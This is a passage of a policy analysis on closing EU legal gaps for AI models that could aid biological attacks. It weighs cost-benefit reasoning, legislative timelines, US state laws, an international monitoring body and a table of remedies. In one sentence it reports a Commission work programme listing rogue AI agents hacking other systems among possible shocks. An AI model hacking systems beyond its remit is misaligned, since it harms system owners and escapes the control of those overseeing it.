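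*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November, governments, researchers and large AI companies made voluntary pledges to check leading models for dangerous abilities and to alert one another to serious incidents. Such pledges can spread good practice to countries with no AI law, but in the EU they largely repeat what providers of systemic-risk models already have to do.

### A small chance of a very large harm

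The strongest reason for legislation is the scale of the possible harm. An infectious agent could spread worldwide from a single release, and nobody could recall it. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, written by independent experts under the economist Monika Schnitzer, lists AI-enabled biological attacks among the threats Europe faces and calls for far-reaching action starting this year.

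A simple calculation shows why a small probability can justify a rule. The rule is worth having, in money terms, if

r × L > C

A rule pays for itself if rL > C, where r is how much the rule reduces the yearly chance of a catastrophe, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens and C is the yearly cost of the rule. If the loss would be €1 trillion and the rule costs €100 million a year, the rule must lower the yearly chance by more than 1 in 10,000 to pay for itself.

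Sceptics can accept the formula but still reject the conclusion. The figures are invented, and no study could detect a change as small as 1 in 10,000. If the assumed loss is large enough, the same reasoning would justify almost any rule, including a ban on teaching virology. The formula also depends on how much danger the rule removes, which may be far less than the danger AI adds. An EU rule would remove none of it if the attacker used a model from outside the EU. Experts also still dispute how much danger AI adds, because uplift studies have produced conflicting results.

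Those doubts are a stronger argument against banning the release of certain models than against requiring developers to test them. A ban would impose a large burden for little benefit if the danger turned out to be small. Mandatory testing would be less burdensome and would produce some of the evidence that both sides lack. The results would not settle the matter, because the available tests measure the danger only indirectly, but nobody is currently required to run even these tests on a narrow biological model.

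Legislators can repeal a rule that proves unnecessary, but a developer cannot take back model weights that people have copied. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a November 2026 joint statement by the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group, recommends letting lower-risk uses move faster while requiring stronger testing for deployments that are risky, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. Publishing the weights of a biological model that can design dangerous agents would be risky and nearly impossible to reverse. By that reasoning, such a model should be assessed before release, even while experts disagree about the size of the danger.

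### Cost, uncertainty and competitiveness

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped steer the Digital Omnibus on AI through Parliament, objects to more rules when Europe's developers already trail their American and Chinese rivals. In the October debate, Kokalari said that the Greens and Socialists who wanted such rules were on a "different planet", according to Soares. The Commission also leans against new rules. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) mentions rogue AI agents hacking other systems among the year's shocks, alongside Russian attacks and wildfires. But it promises further simplification, and its chapter on competitiveness contains a plan for industrial AI and no new law on AI models. The Commission's plans matter more than speeches in Parliament because only the Commission can formally propose such a law, though Parliament can ask for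 one.

Industry complained about uncertainty as well as cost from the start. CCIA Europe's *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024) presents a study that the technology association commissioned from the law professor Martin Ebers, who warned of overregulation and unjustified compliance costs. Ebers also wanted a single method for identifying systemic risks and an evidence-based threshold, and the association asked for codes that specify which risks companies must assess. Both thought the existing Act could provide this. But they complained partly because the rules were too vague, and a short rule stating who must test for biological risk, and how, would make them clearer.

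The Centre for Future Generations reasoned that a company able to spend $100 million on training GPT-4 could afford outside evaluation. A university group that trains a protein model cannot, so a law on biological models would need an inexpensive first step, perhaps a short questionnaire about training data and abilities, with full testing only for the few models that raise concern.

"General-purpose AI" was a lawyers' category with little history in AI research. In *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, Khutsishvili (2025) warns that fixing such categories early "risks legislating yesterday's paradigm into tomorrow's world". A legal definition of "biological AI model" could become just as outdated once ordinary chatbots design proteins. Legislators could reduce this risk by defining models by what they can do and keeping the technical details in an annex that the Commission can update.

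### How long would it take, and what might be lost?

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council gave its final approval in May 2024, and the law entered into force that August, about three years and three months after the proposal. The Commission could not fine a model provider until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. If the Commission proposed a new law in January 2027 and it moved at the same speed, the law would enter into force in spring 2030, and the Commission could start imposing fines in 2032.

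By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 350 between a law's proposal and its entry into force. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would then need about 3 × 10^22, which is below the Commission's usual threshold for calling a model general-purpose. The true factor could be far smaller or larger, but a law based on a compute figure from the year of its proposal would probably be out of date when it entered into force.

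The Digital Omnibus was much faster, taking about eight months from proposal to entry into force. It had a deadline, since the high-risk rules were about to apply, and most governments and companies wanted them delayed. A short amendment on biological models would have no such deadline, though an accident might make it urgent. Long negotiations also have benefits. The Act's first draft did not mention general-purpose models, and legislators added the chapter on them during negotiations.

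Some supporters of the Act fear that reopening it would weaken it. They have reason to, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, moved machinery largely out of the Act and removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. But it also added the ban on AI-made intimate images, which the Commission had not proposed. Legislators can strengthen a law they have reopened, but they are more likely to do so when voters are angry about a harm they have already seen, and no known biological attack has provoked such anger.

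A safer route would be to leave the AI Act unchanged and add a duty for developers of biological models to the Biotech Act, which Parliament and the Council are already negotiating. The proposed Act would set up an expert group to monitor such models but give it no rules to enforce. A new article could require developers to assess the risk of misuse before release and let the Commission demand the results. If the article proved controversial, it might delay the rules on DNA screening, which matter more. In that case, legislators should drop it from the Act and take it up separately.

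### What American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk from the most powerful models. The EU could draw on these laws, which also weaken the argument that a similar European rule would impose entirely new costs.

| Law | In force | What it requires of large developers | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; assess catastrophic risk from internal use; protect whistleblowers | No |
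| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, Senate Bill 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to those in the other two states | Every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, for systemic-risk models | August 2025 | Test the model, reduce risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents | Only outside model evaluation under the voluntary Code, with exceptions |

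California's law explicitly defines catastrophic risk to include a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if that help could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The equivalent EU wording is in a recital and a voluntary code. California's law is also clearer than the EU's rules about internal use of models.

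In other respects the state laws require less than EU law, relying mainly on companies to publish their own plans and follow them. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not include this ban. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), while EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

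US states have not solved the problem of narrow models either. California's law covers models designed for general use and trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so ESM3 falls even further outside its scope than outside the AI Act's.

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of AI companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit could miss a model released soon after the audit ends, but it would show whether the company follows its own procedures. If the audits work, the EU could copy a tested rule. However, they start only in 2028, so they will provide little evidence before the AI Act's general review in 2029.

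### An international monitoring body

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal calls on companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

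Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed the appeal at first, along with von der Leyen. By 25 September the number of countries had reached 26, without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Von der Leyen's signature seems inconsistent with the Commission's claim to have everything in place, because independent evaluation is not mandatory under EU law. The Commission could answer that the appeal asks companies to act and does not call for legislation.

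Others have proposed similar ideas. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. In the October debate, Voss took the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, and the German member Sergey Lagodinsky called for a "restraint treaty" that would include the United States and China. On 12 November, Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that includes a call for an international agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Norway will make frontier model safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

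Without the two countries where most leading developers work, such a body could share test methods and warnings but could not inspect much. The Financial Times reports that the EU hopes for more progress now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress, although von der Leyen expects it to take time, according to Uuk.

The comparison with nuclear inspection also works better for large models than for small ones. Training a leading chatbot takes a data centre that inspectors could find. But the longer training run of ESM3's small version took about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which one processor doing a thousand trillion operations a second could complete in about a month, and no inspectorate would notice it. An international body could therefore help with the largest models, but the EU would still need its own rules for developers of small biological ones.

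### The least drastic remedy for each gap

Most of the gaps do not need a new law on AI models. For each gap, the table gives the mildest measure that would probably close it, or close as much of it as the EU can.

| Gap | Least drastic instrument | New EU legislation? |
|---|---|---|
| Providers choose their own biological tests and baselines | Update the Code; if that fails, common rules by implementing act | No |
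| Outside evaluation depends on a voluntary code | Common rules by implementing act | Probably not |
| No binding limit on acceptable uplift | An amendment that sets the principle, with the tests in a delegated act | Yes |
| Capable general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP | Designation, with biological ability added to the criteria | No |
| Older or weaker general-purpose models that are still dangerous | Designation for their impact; an amended definition if the courts reject this | Perhaps |
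| Narrow biological models | A duty to assess risk before release, added to the Biotech Act | Yes, within a proposal already under negotiation |
| Models that stay inside the company | A one-sentence amendment, unless a court first confirms the Commission's reading | Probably |
| Near misses that companies need not report | Information requests now, then a reporting commitment in the Code | Only to bind companies outside the Code |
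| Little testing for help with chemical weapons | A minimum amount of chemistry testing in the Code | No |
| Dangerous weights that people have already downloaded | Mandatory screening of DNA orders, which would stop some attacks | Yes, the Biotech Act |
| Slow or timid enforcement | More staff and money, and use of the existing powers | No |
| Developers with no business in the EU | An international agreement that includes the United States and China | EU law alone cannot close it |
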